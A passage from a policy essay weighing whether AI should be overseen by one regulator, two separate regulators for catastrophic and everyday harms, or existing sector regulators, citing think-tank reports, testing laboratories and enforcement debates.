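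The main objection to a single regulator is that its officials would neglect whichever duty earns them less credit, as in the multitask model. A future government could also tell them to focus on everyday harms and ignore catastrophic risks such as pathogens, just as British ministers dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's work.

Supporters can reply that a legislature could give each duty its own budget and require separate public reports. This would work fairly well for everyday harms, because outsiders can repeat a test for bias, as New York's auditors did. It would work less well for catastrophic harms, because most results would be secret and the legislature would need its own inspectors with permission to see them.

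### The case for two

Catastrophic and everyday harms may require different methods, which two regulators could use. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, examines bank-style supervision, in which officials can demand information and have wide discretion over how to act on it. Because such power is dangerous, the paper supports it only where the goal is important enough to justify the risk, supervision could achieve that goal, and no other approach would. Frontier developers plausibly meet this standard, but most employers and shops that use AI do not, and ordinary rules, complaints and lawsuits suit them better.

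Separation also limits the damage if a government misuses the safety regulator. Mehta warns that officials could use a reporting system to spy on developers' capabilities, force them to build secret access into their systems, or punish companies that fall out of political favour. If a single agency handled both kinds of harm, a government that controlled it would also hold the public's complaints about AI.

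The difficulty is finding enough experts for two agencies, since a second agency would be of little use if no one there knew enough to question a developer's engineers. Davies and Smakman found that Britain's specialised financial regulators could check one another but had trouble coordinating. They also report claims that small, specialised agencies are easier for industry to capture.

The two regulators could share a testing laboratory. Britain is considering something similar within finance, where about 75 per cent of firms use AI. According to The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026), the Bank of England and the government are weighing common tests of general-purpose models so that each lender doesn't have to run its own. A shared laboratory is a good answer to the shortage, but one kind of harm could still be neglected, because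 someone has to decide which test goes first when a bias test and a weapons test need the same engineers in the same week. A legislature could reserve a share of the laboratory's time for each regulator, which is easier to check than how an agency's staff divide their attention.

### The case for existing regulators

Existing regulators know the businesses they oversee and can start immediately. A rejected applicant can complain to the equality regulator whether or not software was involved. The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, from the Australian government's economic advisers, recommends considering rules that apply to any technology before writing new ones for AI, and adds that regulators need the resources and skills to enforce them.

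Critics object that nobody in this arrangement is responsible for the underlying model, and that penalties are too small to matter. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, says fines from agencies such as the FTC amount to "little more than a budget line" for many of the largest firms. It points instead to US drug regulation, under which a company can't market a drug without approval.

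Larger fines would address part of this but do little about a catastrophe, because no fine could make up for a pandemic, and the developer might not survive to pay it. Supporters of existing regulators therefore sometimes accept an exception for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests clarifying what existing regulators must do and says a new regulator for safety problems specific to frontier AI "may eventually be needed". It notes a debate about whether to create one soon or wait, because safety standards and the science of AI risk are still at an early stage.

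Davies and Smakman argue against waiting for more evidence, because regulators often need legal powers to collect it. The AI Security Institute currently lacks such powers, so it can test only the models that developers agree to show it.
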